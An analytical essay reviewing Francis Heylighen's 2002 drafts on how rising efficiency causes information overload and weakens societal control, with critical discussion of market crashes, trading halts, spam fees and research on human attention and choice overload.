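# Francis Heylighen on information overload and the loss of control in society

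## Heylighen's two papers and the idea of doing more with less

Francis Heylighen is a Belgian cyberneticist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. Cybernetics is the study of how systems such as machines, organisms and societies use information to stay on course. In 2002 Heylighen wrote two linked papers about people receiving more messages and facing more choices than they could deal with, a problem the internet had made familiar. He traced the problem to technical progress, arguing that technology that makes each process in society more efficient also makes society as a whole harder to predict and control. People cannot keep up, he argued, because their capacity for attention hardly grows. His remedy was the "global brain", a system made up of people and computers.

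Heylighen, born in 1960, trained in mathematical physics and worked on quantum mechanics and relativity before turning to the evolution of complex systems, according to the Principia Cybernetica Web's biographical sketch *F. Heylighen*. On his university page, *Francis Heylighen*, he lists himself as research director of the Center Leo Apostel, an interdisciplinary institute. For many years he was an editor of the Principia Cybernetica Project, an international effort begun in 1989 to build a philosophy from evolutionary theory and cybernetics. He now calls it essentially dormant because its founder, Valentin Turchin, has died. In 1996 he founded the Global Brain Group, an e-mail forum that at first admitted only scientists with serious publications on the subject, about ten people. According to Ben Goertzel's profile *Francis Heylighen*, some of the group's liveliest exchanges were about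 whether a brain-like network would take away human freedom.

### The two papers and their status

In *Complexity and Information Overload in Society*, Heylighen (2002) traces chains of cause and effect from growing efficiency to the individual, who has more to consider than a human mind can hold. In the companion paper, *Tackling Complexity and Information Overload*, he examines three kinds of remedy: ways to raise individual intelligence, rules and prices for the use of attention, and computer programs that filter information. He finds each useful but none sufficient, and proposes combining them in one system.

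Both papers survive in a single file, headed as a draft of 12 April 2002 "to be submitted to" the journal *The Information Society*. Heylighen's own list, *Scientific Publications Francis Heylighen*, with entries up to 2011, dates both papers to 2005 and lists them as "submitted" to *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, the second with a slightly different subtitle. On the university's research portal, the entry for the first paper, *Complexity and Information Overload in Society* (2002), classes it as a peer-reviewed article, "Published - 2002", but a note in the same entry still lists it as "submitted". No published journal version of either paper has been found, so it is safest to treat both as drafts.

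Heylighen (2007) published the central idea in *The Global Superorganism*, an article in the journal *Social Evolution & History*. He argues that reduced friction makes interactions more complex and some processes unstable, so society needs a stronger capacity for information processing and control. The same year, he published a book chapter on the path from ephemeralization, his term for rising efficiency, to the global brain. But the detailed argument and the figures discussed below come from the 2002 draft.

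### What control means

Heylighen uses "control" to mean the ability to keep a system near a goal by correcting disturbances. The human body, for example, keeps its temperature around 36.5 degrees Celsius by sweating or shivering as the weather changes. No single part of a system has to do the correcting. In a market, Heylighen's favourite social example, a shortage raises the price of a good, the higher price leads producers to make more of it, and the shortage shrinks, although no one is in charge. A society can therefore lose control even if no government ever had it, and might regain it without anyone taking command.

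In *Buffering, feedback, feedforward* (2001), on the Principia Cybernetica Web, Heylighen and the systems scientist Cliff Joslyn distinguished three ways to keep a system near its goal. A heated room illustrates all three.

- Buffering absorbs disturbances passively. A thick wall softens swings in the outside temperature, though it cannot by itself keep the room warmer than the average outdoors.
- Feedback corrects a disturbance after it appears. The thermostat measures the room, finds it a tenth of a degree too cold and turns on the heating.
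- Feedforward predicts a disturbance and acts before it arrives. A sensor outside the house registers falling temperatures, and the heating starts while the room is still warm.

Feedforward is less reliable than feedback, though it sounds better. Someone may light the oven just as the outside sensor turns on the heating, and no set of sensors can cover every such case. A purely predictive system doesn't check its results, so its errors accumulate. Feedback can act only after an error has occurred, but it works well because most deviations grow gradually and a sensitive controller can catch them while they are small.

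How well it works depends on how strongly the system reacts. In the simplest steady case, where the correction is *G* times the remaining deviation, a disturbance of size *d* leaves a deviation of *d*/(1 + *G*). With *G* = 9, a cold spell that would have cooled the room by ten degrees cools it by one. Heylighen, following the control theorist William Powers, likewise says that small deviations must produce comparatively large actions.

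The distinction is important in the 2002 papers. At the end of the second, Heylighen grants that not even a superhuman intelligence could reliably predict a chaotic society, meaning one in which tiny differences grow into large ones. He argues that detailed prediction is unnecessary as long as the system reacts quickly and adequately, so he relies on feedback. Yet Heylighen and Joslyn had written the year before that feedback comes too late when a disturbance is sudden or develops very fast. In their example, if someone points a gun at you, you had better move before you feel the bullet. Heylighen warns about fast-growing disturbances in the first of the 2002 papers, so his proposal works only if the network reacts faster than they spread through it.

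### Society as an organism

Both papers rest on the idea that society is like a living organism. The comparison goes back at least to Aristotle, and the nineteenth-century philosopher Herbert Spencer built a sociology on it. Heylighen restates it in cybernetic terms. Society has a metabolism: mines and farms take in raw materials, transport networks circulate them, and sewers carry off the waste. It also has a nervous system. Reporters and researchers serve as its senses, libraries serve as its memory, and governments, markets and voters make its decisions. A "superorganism" is an organism made up of other organisms, such as an ant colony, and Heylighen thinks global society grows more like one as technology ties people together.

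Most sociologists have stopped comparing society to an organism. The comparison plays down conflict and makes individuals look like cells serving a collective, which uncomfortably recalls totalitarian states. Heylighen replies that biologists themselves no longer see organisms as rigid hierarchies, and that the model should be judged by its usefulness, whether or not society is strictly an organism. This answers the objection about hierarchy better than the one about conflict. People lack the shared genes and largely shared interests of an animal's cells, as he admits when he likens humanity to sponges and slime molds, whose cells can also survive alone. Leaving out conflict matters once somebody has to decide which goals a collective system should pursue. His argument about the loss of control can be judged without accepting the comparison, since it depends only on how causes spread and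 how much people can take in.

The global brain is this organism's emerging, intelligent nervous system. In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, Heylighen defines it as the collectively intelligent network that people form with their computers, knowledge bases and communication links. He calls it a metaphor and credits the expression to the British physicist Peter Russell, who used it in 1982. No person, organization or machine controls the network, and its knowledge is spread over all its parts. Heylighen has kept to the idea. He and Marta Lenartowicz introduced a special issue on it in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, the journal to which he had once submitted the two drafts. *The Global Brain as a Model of the Future Information Society* (Heylighen, 2017) still describes a nervous system for a social superorganism.

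### Ephemeralization

The argument's first premise is that efficiency keeps rising. Heylighen borrows the word "ephemeralization" from the designer Buckminster Fuller, who used it to mean constantly doing more with less, so that the same result takes less time, effort, energy or material.

Heylighen starts from this idea because people otherwise find it hard to agree on what counts as progress. Some see a pest-resistant crop as an improvement, while others see it as meddling with nature. But he thinks doing more with less helps with any goal. It also helps in competition. Whether competitors build cars, sell soft drinks or seek religious converts, whoever gets more out of the same investment has an advantage, other things being equal. Rivals must copy the better method or disappear. As long as new methods keep appearing and the less productive ones keep losing, productivity will keep rising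 without anyone planning it.

The reasoning is sound, but its condition "other things being equal" excludes many cases. A monopoly or a protective law can shelter an inefficient method for a long time. Competition also rewards a method that saves the competitor's resources, even if it wastes other people's. Junk e-mail, which Heylighen himself discusses, costs the sender almost nothing but wastes the time of millions of recipients. The argument supports a strong tendency for competitors to use fewer of their own resources, but it does not show that society as a whole wastes less and less.

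Heylighen adds that the process speeds itself up. From the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries onward, scientists searched systematically for discoveries instead of waiting for lucky ones. Each gain in efficiency then makes it easier to develop, test and communicate the next idea, creating a positive feedback in which each increase causes another. In an earlier version of the argument, *Technological acceleration* (1998), published on the Principia Cybernetica Web, he singled out communication as the decisive link, because the long delay between one scientist's writing and another's reading had been the main bottleneck of research. He also pointed to the shrinking gap between invention and general use. The typewriter, first patented in 1714, became common only at the end of the nineteenth century. Vacuum cleaners and refrigerators took thirty or forty years to reach peak production, while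 CD players and video recorders spread through society in about ten. These few consumer products illustrate his point but cannot establish a general law of acceleration.

His most striking numbers concern the sending of information. Suppose a letter contains 10,000 bytes, or 80,000 bits, and a courier on horseback needs a month to deliver it. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so the letter travels at roughly 0.03 bits per second. Heylighen continues the series up to his own day:

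| Means of sending | Bits per second | Compared with the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Letter by courier | 0.03 | 1 |
| Telegraph, a little over two seconds per character | 3 | 100 times |
| Computer links of the 1960s | 300 | 10,000 times |
| Basic modem, 2002 | 60,000 | 2 million times |
| Optical fibre, 2002 | billions | about 100 billion times |

In the 1998 version, the fibre carried 300 million bits per second and the total increase was 10 billion times, so by his reckoning the best lines had become ten times faster in four years. Transport speed increased far less, on the order of a thousandfold. Magellan's ships needed more than two years to sail around the world, while a supersonic plane needed less than a day.

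The figure of 100 billion is less reliable than it looks, because it comes from comparing a single letter with a cable that many people share. By the same arithmetic, a courier carrying a thousand letters would have moved 30 bits per second, more than the telegraph. It is fairer to compare one person with a letter to one person with a modem, which gives a still enormous increase of about two million times. The courier's main handicap was delay, since a full bag arrives no sooner than a single letter. For control, delay matters at least as much as volume, because a correction that arrives a month late is of little use.

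Heylighen concludes from such examples that most of the old physical constraints have practically vanished for people in rich countries. Distance hardly affects the effort of getting goods or information, most purchases take hours at most, and energy from a socket costs a small part of one's income. He notes that food prices had fallen by 75 percent in real terms over half a century.

Heylighen concedes that many things remain scarcer than people would like, and that ecologists are right that the present use of many resources is unsustainable. He sets these problems aside in the hope that ephemeralization will sooner or later remove them. This is only a hope, because a process can use less material for each product but more in total if output grows faster than the savings, and nothing in the argument from competition rules that out. But the concession only slightly weakens his main thesis,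 which is about the problems that efficiency creates where it succeeds.

### The thesis

Heylighen argues that efficiency lowers friction, his word for every loss that weakens an effect as it passes from one cause to the next. With less friction, events reach further and faster and have more side effects, and some get out of control. People who want to control their own affairs must then consider more information, but the amount they can take in stays nearly fixed. Each technical advance widens this gap, and nobody can stop these advances because competition drives them. He concludes that the only way out is to increase the capacity to decide by joining people and computers into a single self-organizing system.

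Each step can be disputed. Lower friction need not weaken control, because the channels that spread a disturbance also carry the warning and the remedy. Human attention may not be the limit if people can safely ignore most of what reaches them or leave it to others and to machines. A network that no one directs might restore control, as Heylighen expects, or it might amplify the disturbances it is supposed to correct.

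## Why greater efficiency might weaken control

Friction wastes effort, but it also stops things that ought to stop. Heylighen points out that a skater on ice goes faster than a runner on concrete, but walking on ice is dangerous because almost nothing stops a slip once it starts. He argues that technology similarly reduces friction in society, so that goods and messages travel with less loss, but so do poisons, rumours and panics.

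### Longer chains of cause and effect

Heylighen compares friction in society to soft clay. A ball of clay absorbs the blow of a cue and barely moves, whereas a billiard ball turns nearly all the energy of the blow into motion. In a row of billiard balls, each ball strikes the next a little more slowly, until one stops short and the chain breaks. A good shot may set a dozen balls moving on a hard, smooth table, but the chain may break after one if the balls and the table are soft.

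Halving the friction at each link roughly doubles an effect's reach, as a simple calculation that is not in the paper shows. If every link passes on a fraction *f* of the effect, *f*ⁿ is left after *n* links. Suppose that nobody notices an effect once it has fallen below a tenth of its original strength. If each link loses 20 percent, the effect gets that weak after 11 links. With a loss of 10 percent it takes 22 links, and with a loss of 5 percent it takes 45.

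Heylighen's main real-world example is the Belgian dioxin scandal of 1999. Recycled vegetable oil, probably mixed with motor oil that contained the toxic chemicals dioxin and PCBs, went into animal feed. Chickens ate the feed, and shops across the country sold their meat and eggs before anyone discovered the contamination. Many countries stopped importing Belgian food.

The dioxin case is a better example of how far a problem can spread than of how much harm it can do. A fixed amount of poison is diluted as it spreads, so less of it reaches each person. The article in *Nature* that Heylighen cites describes the episode in its title as "unlikely to have affected public health". The alarm did far more visible damage than the dioxin, and alarm is information, which people can copy without using it up. A story spread by word of mouth loses details at every retelling and usually dies out, but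 a forwarded e-mail arrives complete however many people have passed it on. This is how warnings about non-existent computer viruses came to frighten millions of users.

### Growth without brakes

Unlike a poison, an infection multiplies as it spreads, because each case can cause several more. Such growth stops only when it runs out of resources, which for a disease are people to infect and contact between them. Greater efficiency makes resources easier to reach, so Heylighen expects explosive growth to become more common.

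Heylighen illustrates this with a computer virus that spreads from each infected machine to one more every day. One infection becomes 1,024 after ten days and 1,048,576 after twenty. He supposes that engineers can diagnose the virus at about a thousand infections and need some ten days to organize a response. At a million infections, large parts of the network have probably shut down and can no longer react. With daily doubling, the engineers respond just in time.

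The virus has to double about ten times to get from a thousand to a million, so the time left to respond is always about ten times the doubling time.

| Doubling time | From first infection to 1,000 | From 1,000 to a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10 days | 10 days |
| 12 hours | 5 days | 5 days |
| 2.4 hours | 1 day | 1 day |

Earlier detection alone cannot make up for a tenfold rise in how fast the virus spreads. Engineers who spot it at 100 infections instead of 1,000 gain only 3.3 doublings. Even if they notice the first infection, they have about twenty doublings before it reaches a million, or two days on the fastest network in the table.

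The example assumes that the virus spreads in proportion to the speed of the network, which is true if transmission is what limits it. If the virus spreads only when someone opens an attachment, a faster cable makes little difference. The doubling also slows once few vulnerable machines are left. But as long as growth is exponential, halving the doubling time halves the time left to respond, whether to a virus, a rumour or a wave of selling.

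### More side effects

Most events have several effects at once. In Heylighen's example, a poor harvest may bring local famine, higher food prices, more imports, political unrest and higher share prices for food producers, and each of these has effects of its own. Some of them feed back into the original cause. He compares the result to billiard balls scattered over a table. One shot sends balls colliding from all directions, and the less friction there is, the longer they keep colliding.

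Prediction also begins to fail in a branching network, because the number of factors behind any one outcome grows very quickly and tiny differences at the start can change the result. A single chain is harder to control when it runs faster, but someone who knows how each link works can still predict where it will lead.

An example with invented numbers, not Heylighen's, shows how suddenly the change can come. If every event has three possible effects, each occurring independently with probability 0.3, an event directly causes 0.9 further events on average. The expected number shrinks by a tenth at each step, and the cascade produces about nine further events on average before it dies out. If lower friction raises the probability to 0.5, each event directly causes 1.5 others on average. The expected number then grows by half at each step, reaching about 58 events at the tenth. The turning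 point is a probability of one third, so a modest fall in friction can turn a disturbance that fades into one that spreads.

Chance also matters more above the turning point. At a probability of 0.5, about 24 percent of cascades die out on their own, while the rest grow without limit. Two identical events can therefore end very differently, and even someone who knows the exact probabilities cannot predict which one will grow.

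The illustration is incomplete because it treats every effect as a further disturbance. In Heylighen's example, higher prices after a poor harvest attract imports, which relieve the famine. Bad roads protect a region from food scares elsewhere, but they also keep grain out when its own crop fails. More connections make society harder to control only if they spread more disturbance than relief, or spread disturbance faster.

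### Whether correction can keep up

In the virus example, people succeed if they can respond within about ten doubling times. If technology halves both the doubling time and the response time, they have as much control as before. Efficiency weakens control only if it speeds up disturbances more than it speeds up correction.

The argument must therefore assume that some part of the response does not get faster, most obviously human decision-making. Suppose that health officials once waited ten days for news of an outbreak and took five more to decide what to do. If the outbreak doubled every two days, under the rule they had about twenty days, so fifteen was soon enough. Now the news arrives at once, but people travel more and the outbreak doubles every six hours. The officials still need five days to decide, so they fail even though they respond three times as fast as before, because they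 now have only two and a half days.

This assumption is reasonable for institutions that have to gather evidence, hold meetings, follow legal procedures or win consent. It is much weaker where people have chosen the response in advance and a machine carries it out, as when a fuse cuts off the current. Heylighen accepts this when he relies on fast feedback instead of detailed prediction. So his claim that efficiency weakens control must be limited to societies whose important corrections still depend on slow human deliberation.

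Financial markets offer evidence on both sides. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010), by the staffs of the US regulators of futures and securities, describes trading that runs in microseconds, while the regulators' own data collection was neither standardized nor fully automated. This is the kind of gap between activity and oversight that concerns Heylighen. However, Gould (1988), testifying after the crash of 1987, pointed out that daily volatility had been moderate to low from 1983 through 1986, while futures trading grew rapidly. He saw no evidence of any increase in volatility outside the months from October 1987 to January 1988. If less friction always reduced stability, volatility should have risen as futures trading grew, although the period is short and the exception includes a severe crash.

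### The crash of 1987

Heylighen's main example of runaway feedback is the stock market crash of Black Monday, 19 October 1987, though he calls it "Black Wednesday". In his account, computer programs offered shares for sale when prices fell below a set value, the sales pushed prices lower, and the lower prices set off more sales. Booms and busts had always reinforced themselves, but he argues that traders no longer had the delay in which they used to ask whether a share had really lost its value or was just temporarily cheap.

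The official inquiry, by the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), found much the same loop. A bad trade deficit and a proposed tax law started a decline, which set off mechanical selling by institutions that used "portfolio insurance", a strategy of selling as prices fall to limit losses. Other traders saw this coming and sold first, which made the insurers sell again. On 19 October the Dow Jones index fell by 508 points, or 22.6 percent. That day three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of stock, and three sold futures worth another $2.8 billion. Over four trading days US shares lost about $1 trillion in value, although only 3 percent of them changed hands.

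Portfolio insurance complicates the comparison of speeds, because it also matters whose goal a correction serves. Each investor who used it was practising control. When prices fell, a quick correction limited the damage to that investor's portfolio, but it was a disturbance for everyone else. Faster feedback for individual investors therefore made the market as a whole less stable.

Too much friction also did harm. Prices in the stock and futures markets normally stay close because traders buy in the cheaper market and sell in the more expensive one. After midday on 19 October, the New York exchange's automated order system was no longer useful for this. Traders also feared that clearinghouses, which settle the trades, might fail. Prices in the two markets diverged, and both markets nearly went into free fall.

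Heylighen reports that the investigation recommended building delays into the trading programs. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms recommended broader changes: one agency to coordinate the rules that affect several markets, a unified clearing system, consistent margin requirements (the deposits that limit trading on borrowed money), information systems that monitor related markets, and "circuit breakers" such as price limits and coordinated trading halts. Circuit breakers add friction to the whole market only in an emergency, while unified clearing and better monitoring remove friction from the response.

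### Do trading halts calm markets?

The US exchanges adopted coordinated trading halts in 1988. According to the *Working Group Staff Report on Circuit Breakers*, they were meant to replace the improvised and destabilizing halts that occur anyway when a market runs out of buyers. This aim is modest because it only requires planned halts to be better than chaotic ones, not better than smooth trading. Gould warned that narrow limits that often shut the market would be "self-defeating" because prices must be able to move to new levels.

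The flash crash of 6 May 2010 is the strongest evidence for briefly pausing trading. In about four and a half minutes, US share prices fell by 5 to 6 percent, on top of earlier losses. At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the main stock-index future for five seconds. The SEC and CFTC staffs wrote in their final report that selling pressure eased during the pause and buyers returned. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover.

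The five-second pause was far too short for people to work out what a company is worth, which Heylighen thought was the purpose of a delay. It seems to have worked by interrupting trading programs long enough for new orders to arrive, though no one can know what would have happened without it. The pause also covered only one market, and some individual shares kept falling after the futures price had steadied, a few of them to a penny.

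Regulators concluded that they needed more such pauses. *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings* calls for "deep breath mechanisms" in markets where computers trade in nanoseconds. CNNMoney (2010) reported that the SEC approved a rule in June that stops trading in a stock for five minutes if its price has moved by 10 percent in the previous five. The new rules did not prevent the next scare, on 24 August 2015, when, according to Encyclopedia.pub, the prices of many exchange-traded funds diverged from the value of the shares they held. Halts can contribute to such a problem, because traders cannot easily price a fund while some of the shares it holds are not trading.

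A trading halt can also speed up the fall it is meant to stop if investors expect it. Those who fear being locked in sell before the price reaches the limit, which pushes the price closer to it. Economists call this the magnet effect. In January 2016, China introduced market-wide halts that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 percent fall. The halts closed the market early twice in the first week, and regulators suspended the system. These cases support using short pauses to break a feedback loop between machines. They are much weaker evidence that stopping a market calms people who have good reason to sell.

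### Charging for speed

Another way to add friction is to tax transactions. Heylighen mentions the tax on currency transactions that the economist James Tobin proposed to discourage speculation and very fast international transfers of money. Because it falls on each transaction, even a small tax weighs most on those who trade often. At an illustrative rate of 0.1 percent, a trader who buys and sells the same sum of currency on each of 240 days a year would pay 48 percent of that sum in tax over the year. An investor who buys and sells it once in ten years would pay 0.2 percent in all.

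A tax of a tenth of a percent on currency trades may reduce everyday speculation, but it hardly slows a panic, which is the runaway process that Heylighen worries about. Someone who expects a currency to lose a fifth of its value will gladly pay the tax to get out. The tax may also drive away traders who would have bought when others were selling. Heylighen offers it as an example of deliberate friction and gives no evidence that it works.

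In the second paper, Heylighen himself proposes a charge on e-mail. Deleting a junk message takes about a second, so a mailing to 100 million people wastes about 27,800 hours of their time, or roughly 700 working weeks. A fee of 10 cents per addressee would raise the cost of that mailing from almost nothing to $10 million. Heylighen would let the government collect the money as a tax or have it go straight to the recipient, who could waive it for friends, colleagues and welcome messages.

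At $20 an hour, the lost time is worth about $560,000, so the sender would pay about eighteen times the damage. The fee would make spam much harder to profit from, though. If each sale earns a spammer $20, a free mailing makes money even when only a hundred people out of 100 million buy. With the fee, the spammer needs 500,000 buyers, or one in 200, to break even.

Experiments support part of the idea. In *Pricing Electronic Mail to Solve the Problem of Spam*, Kraut, Sunder and colleagues (2005) reported two laboratory experiments in which people had to pay postage on e-mail. Senders became more selective and sent fewer messages. But recipients did not take higher postage as a sign that a message was important, so the price did not help them decide what deserved attention. Sunder, Cronin and colleagues (2002) had reported the same two results in the year of Heylighen's drafts. The experiments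 cannot show how professional spammers would behave. Spammers might send their mail from other people's hijacked computers and leave the owners to pay the postage.

Postage also discourages messages that people want. Heylighen thought 10 cents too little to make anyone think twice about writing to a loved one. Sunder told the Yale Daily News, "If you've got to pay for something, you'll think twice about it." A club that mails a newsletter to 5,000 members would owe $500 an issue if none of them waived the fee. Filters don't charge senders, but in the economic model of *Spam*, filters alone can make matters worse, because spammers try to get past them by sending each person several versions of the same message. Charging senders or receivers can reduce spam, with or without filters.

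### Why brakes are not enough

Heylighen thought that frictionless systems need additional controls, and he seriously considered delays, taxes and fees. But he noticed that they seem odd in a world that values speed above almost everything. His premise about competition explains why they are hard to introduce, since an exchange that slows its traders or an e-mail service that charges its users loses customers to rivals that do neither, unless all of them accept the same rule.

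Slowing processes down also leaves much of the overload in place. An e-mail fee drives out junk, but people would waive it for friends, employers and colleagues, whose messages keep increasing. The money from the fee doesn't give anyone more attention either. The Principia Cybernetica Web's *Attention Economy* explains that attention is not a tradable good. A pop star cannot use the attention of millions of fans to read the mail, and can at best turn it into money and hire help. A delay in one market also doesn't reduce the number of factors that affect that market. Heylighen therefore wanted society to process more information as well as slow some processes down.

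Veitas and Weinbaum (2016), in *Living Cognitive Society*, are more pessimistic about slowing a system down. They argue that in a highly connected and fast-changing society, attempts to impose stability stop working and increase tension and fragility. Their argument is philosophical and not based on measured cases. The five-second trading pause of 2010 is evidence against it, because that added control apparently worked. However, it worked because the trading programs could make use of five seconds, whereas a government that needs months to understand a banking crisis gains very little from a fifteen-minute halt.

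## Whether human attention is the limit

Efficiency can weaken control only if some part of society's response stays slow while everything else speeds up. Heylighen thinks that part is human attention, and his example of a letter sent by courier shows why. A letter of 10,000 characters took a month to arrive, whereas a modem of 2002 could deliver it in a little over a second. A good reader still needs about six minutes to read it, so reading has gone from a negligible part of the delay to nearly all of it.

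### How overload arises

Printing and postage once cost enough that people mainly passed on what they thought important. Heylighen argues that the internet has almost abolished both the cost and the selection. Anyone can write a message in five minutes and send it to thousands of people. He uses the writer David Shenk's term "data smog" for the irrelevant, unclear or false material that results. In *Change and Information Overload* (Principia Cybernetica Web, 1999), he compared the effects of data smog to those of a diet too rich in calories. Information used to be scarce, so people went on gathering it after they had enough.

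Better filters might remove the bad information, but Heylighen thinks more of the good information has become relevant too. When events have more distant effects, a rebellion in a faraway African country may send refugees to your own or raise the value of your copper shares. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, billions of people suddenly felt they needed to understand Afghan politics.

People overloaded with information have to ignore some of it. Heylighen argues that they cannot choose well what to ignore, because they have to process an item to knowingly reject it. They therefore miss information more or less at random, and they feel a loss of control because they know they are missing something but not what. If they respond by collecting more information, they run into the same limit again.

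Heylighen overstates the difficulty. People can reject most junk mail by glancing at the sender's name, and his second paper recommends rough rules of this kind. People can also check their rules by sampling. Suppose someone discards 10,000 messages, later reads 100 of them picked at random and finds nothing important. They can then be fairly certain that no more than about 3 percent of the discarded messages mattered. But that could still be 300 messages, and one of them might have contained medical news that would have saved their life. Sampling shows how well a rule works on average but reveals little about rare, serious misses.

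### How much a person can take in

Heylighen gives two figures for the limit on human attention. The psychologist George Miller found that people can keep about seven items in working memory, the short-term store they use for thinking. Another psychologist, Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, put the brain's maximum processing rate at 126 bits per second.

Psychologists still disagree about whether working memory holds seven "chunks". A chunk is whatever a person has learned to treat as one unit. The digits 1, 9, 1 and 4 are four chunks for a small child but one for someone who recognises the year 1914. Nelson Cowan reviewed the experiments and put the limit at about four chunks, while other researchers kept finding six or seven. In *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024) gave people the tasks behind both estimates. When they showed the coloured squares used in one task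 only briefly, the two results differed by only about one unit. They think that both tasks draw on the same capacity, but that people doing the squares task use one unit for the procedure itself.

The figure of 126 bits per second is less reliable. Peachpit's *Optimizing Flow in Web Design* explains that it comes from multiplying seven chunks by 18 moments of attention per second. This counts each chunk as one bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Most chunks hold more than that. A random decimal digit holds 3.3 bits, so if the chunks are digits, the result is about 420 bits per second. Using Cowan's four chunks, at one bit each, gives 72 bits per second.

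Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, arrived at a much lower figure by looking at what people do and counting only differences in behaviour that matter to the task. An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character adds only about one bit, so the typist produces about ten bits per second. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, the same typing would carry 48 bits per second, but typists slow down sharply when they have to copy random characters.

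| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits (1,467 in five minutes) | 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded (65 bits in 5.5 seconds) | 12 |
| Listening to spoken English | 13 |
| Memorizing a deck of cards (226 bits in 12.74 seconds) | 18 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Recognizing objects | 30 to 50 |

Zheng and Meister summarize such results as "about 10 bits/s", although the highest rate is ten times the lowest. According to Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, they searched earlier studies, popular science articles and Guinness World Records; they ran no experiments of their own. The tenfold range matters little compared with the roughly one billion bits per second that the senses take in. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected in The New York Times (2024) that they had left out the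 unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. But he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks, which are Heylighen's concern.

The ten bits measure only a person's choices, so the lower limit may strengthen Heylighen's case less than it seems to. Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that practised movements, the body and shared knowledge account for the rest of what people do and convey. With a Rubik's cube, a person chooses only which face to turn, while the fingers manage grip and balance without adding to the count. Likewise, a few words can convey a great deal between people who share a history and a subject.

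Choosing can take very little attention if someone has organized the options. Twenty yes-or-no questions are enough to single out one possibility among a million, and answering them at ten bits per second takes two seconds. Looking at a million possibilities one by one, at a second each, takes more than eleven days. Attention is therefore a severe limit where nobody has sorted the options, or where people cannot trust the sorting.

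Heylighen also asked whether people could raise the limit. Average IQ scores had risen by about three points per decade for at least a century, which he attributed to better food, health and mental stimulation, among other causes. He hoped for further gains from education and even from drugs that improve memory. But he thought such gains were linear at best, while the number of options grows exponentially. The two trends are hard to compare exactly because IQ points do not measure bits per second, but people do not read two million times faster than they did when couriers carried messages.

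### Evidence of harm

Heylighen's main evidence that overload makes people ill is a 1996 survey of about 1,300 managers in five countries. Reuters, which sold news and business information, commissioned the survey for its report *Dying for Information?* Two thirds of the managers reported increased tension because of information overload, and one third reported ill health. The psychologist David Lewis, who analysed the answers, proposed the name "Information Fatigue Syndrome".

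The survey is weak evidence that information overload caused the managers' symptoms. The managers judged both their symptoms and the causes themselves, and there was no comparison group of similar managers who received less information. A single survey also cannot show that the problem was growing. On the 1999 Principia Cybernetica Web page where he cited the survey, Heylighen argued that few people understand how much overload contributes to their anxiety, because it is so abstract, and that they blame crime, unemployment or immigration instead. If people are that bad at identifying the causes of their distress, the managers may have been wrong to blame information.

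Experiments on decisions give better support. Eppler and Mengis (2004), in *The Concept of Information Overload*, reviewed research from management, accounting, marketing and related fields. They described an upside-down U curve, in which more information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse. That point depends on the person, the task and how the information is presented. Koltay (2017), in *The bright side of information*, reviewed ways of easing overload and found that good design, critical reading and better personal filing can help. So more information does harm decisions under some conditions, but the harm depends on more than volume.

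In 2002, Heylighen also described a loss of meaning as a possible effect of growing complexity. Heylighen, Beigi and Vidal (2024) argue in *The Third Story of the Universe* that a more volatile and complex world has eroded people's "sense of coherence", the degree to which they find the world comprehensible, manageable and meaningful. Neither the survey nor the experiments on decisions can support a claim that broad.

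### Too many options

People can be overloaded with possible actions as well as with messages. Heylighen calls an excess of possible actions "opportunity overload". For example, a tired person can try a herbal tea, an antioxidant cocktail, a relaxation technique or an electromagnetic device. Most of the differences may be trivial, but one product might be dangerous and another might lengthen the person's life. Nobody can compare them all, so people worry that they have missed the best one.

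The best-known experiment on the subject appeared in *When Choice is Demotivating* (Iyengar and Lepper, 2000), two years before Heylighen's drafts. Iyengar and Lepper set up a tasting table in a grocery shop with either 24 jams or 6. More customers stopped at the large display, but only 3 percent of them bought jam, compared with 30 percent of those who stopped at the small one.

Later experiments often failed to find such an effect. Scheibehenne and colleagues (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, combined 63 results from 50 experiments and found a mean effect of virtually zero. But the results varied widely, and a mean near zero can hide harm in some situations and benefit in others. Chernev and colleagues (2015), in *Choice Overload*, looked for the conditions that matter and found that large choice sets do more harm when the options are hard to compare, the decision itself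 is difficult, people are unsure what they want, or they want to decide with little effort.

The two analyses are consistent, and together they narrow Heylighen's claim. A longer menu does not harm someone who already knows which pizza to order, whereas a tired person choosing among unfamiliar treatments meets most of the conditions for harm. Growth in the number of options is therefore a poor measure of opportunity overload, since a shop that adds a hundred products but sorts them well may be easier to use than before. However, the experiments mostly concern small purchases and similar choices, so they cannot show how a government copes with thousands of possible policies.

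### The productivity paradox

Heylighen thought that overload also holds back the economy. Computers entered offices around 1980, but the economists he cites saw clear gains in productivity only from 1995 on. Others had attributed such delays to slow institutions, as with electric power, which took about 20 years to raise productivity noticeably. Heylighen added that a powerful technology has too many possible uses for anyone to study in advance. The refrigerator did little more than replace the ice cellar, so people had to learn almost nothing to use it. The computer looked at first like a faster calculator, and only later did people use it to publish, make films and sell goods.

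People find the best uses by trial and error, and some obvious ideas turn out badly. Putting an e-mail address on a home page seemed a good way to hear from customers until spammers began collecting such addresses by the million. Meanwhile, the new options take up attention that people need for their ordinary work. Improving one step may also achieve nothing if another step is the bottleneck.

This account is plausible, but Heylighen offers no measurement that separates overload from ordinary costs such as retraining staff or replacing old machines. Productivity also recovered after 1995 while the amount of information kept growing, which is better evidence for a period of learning than for a permanent limit that attention sets on output.

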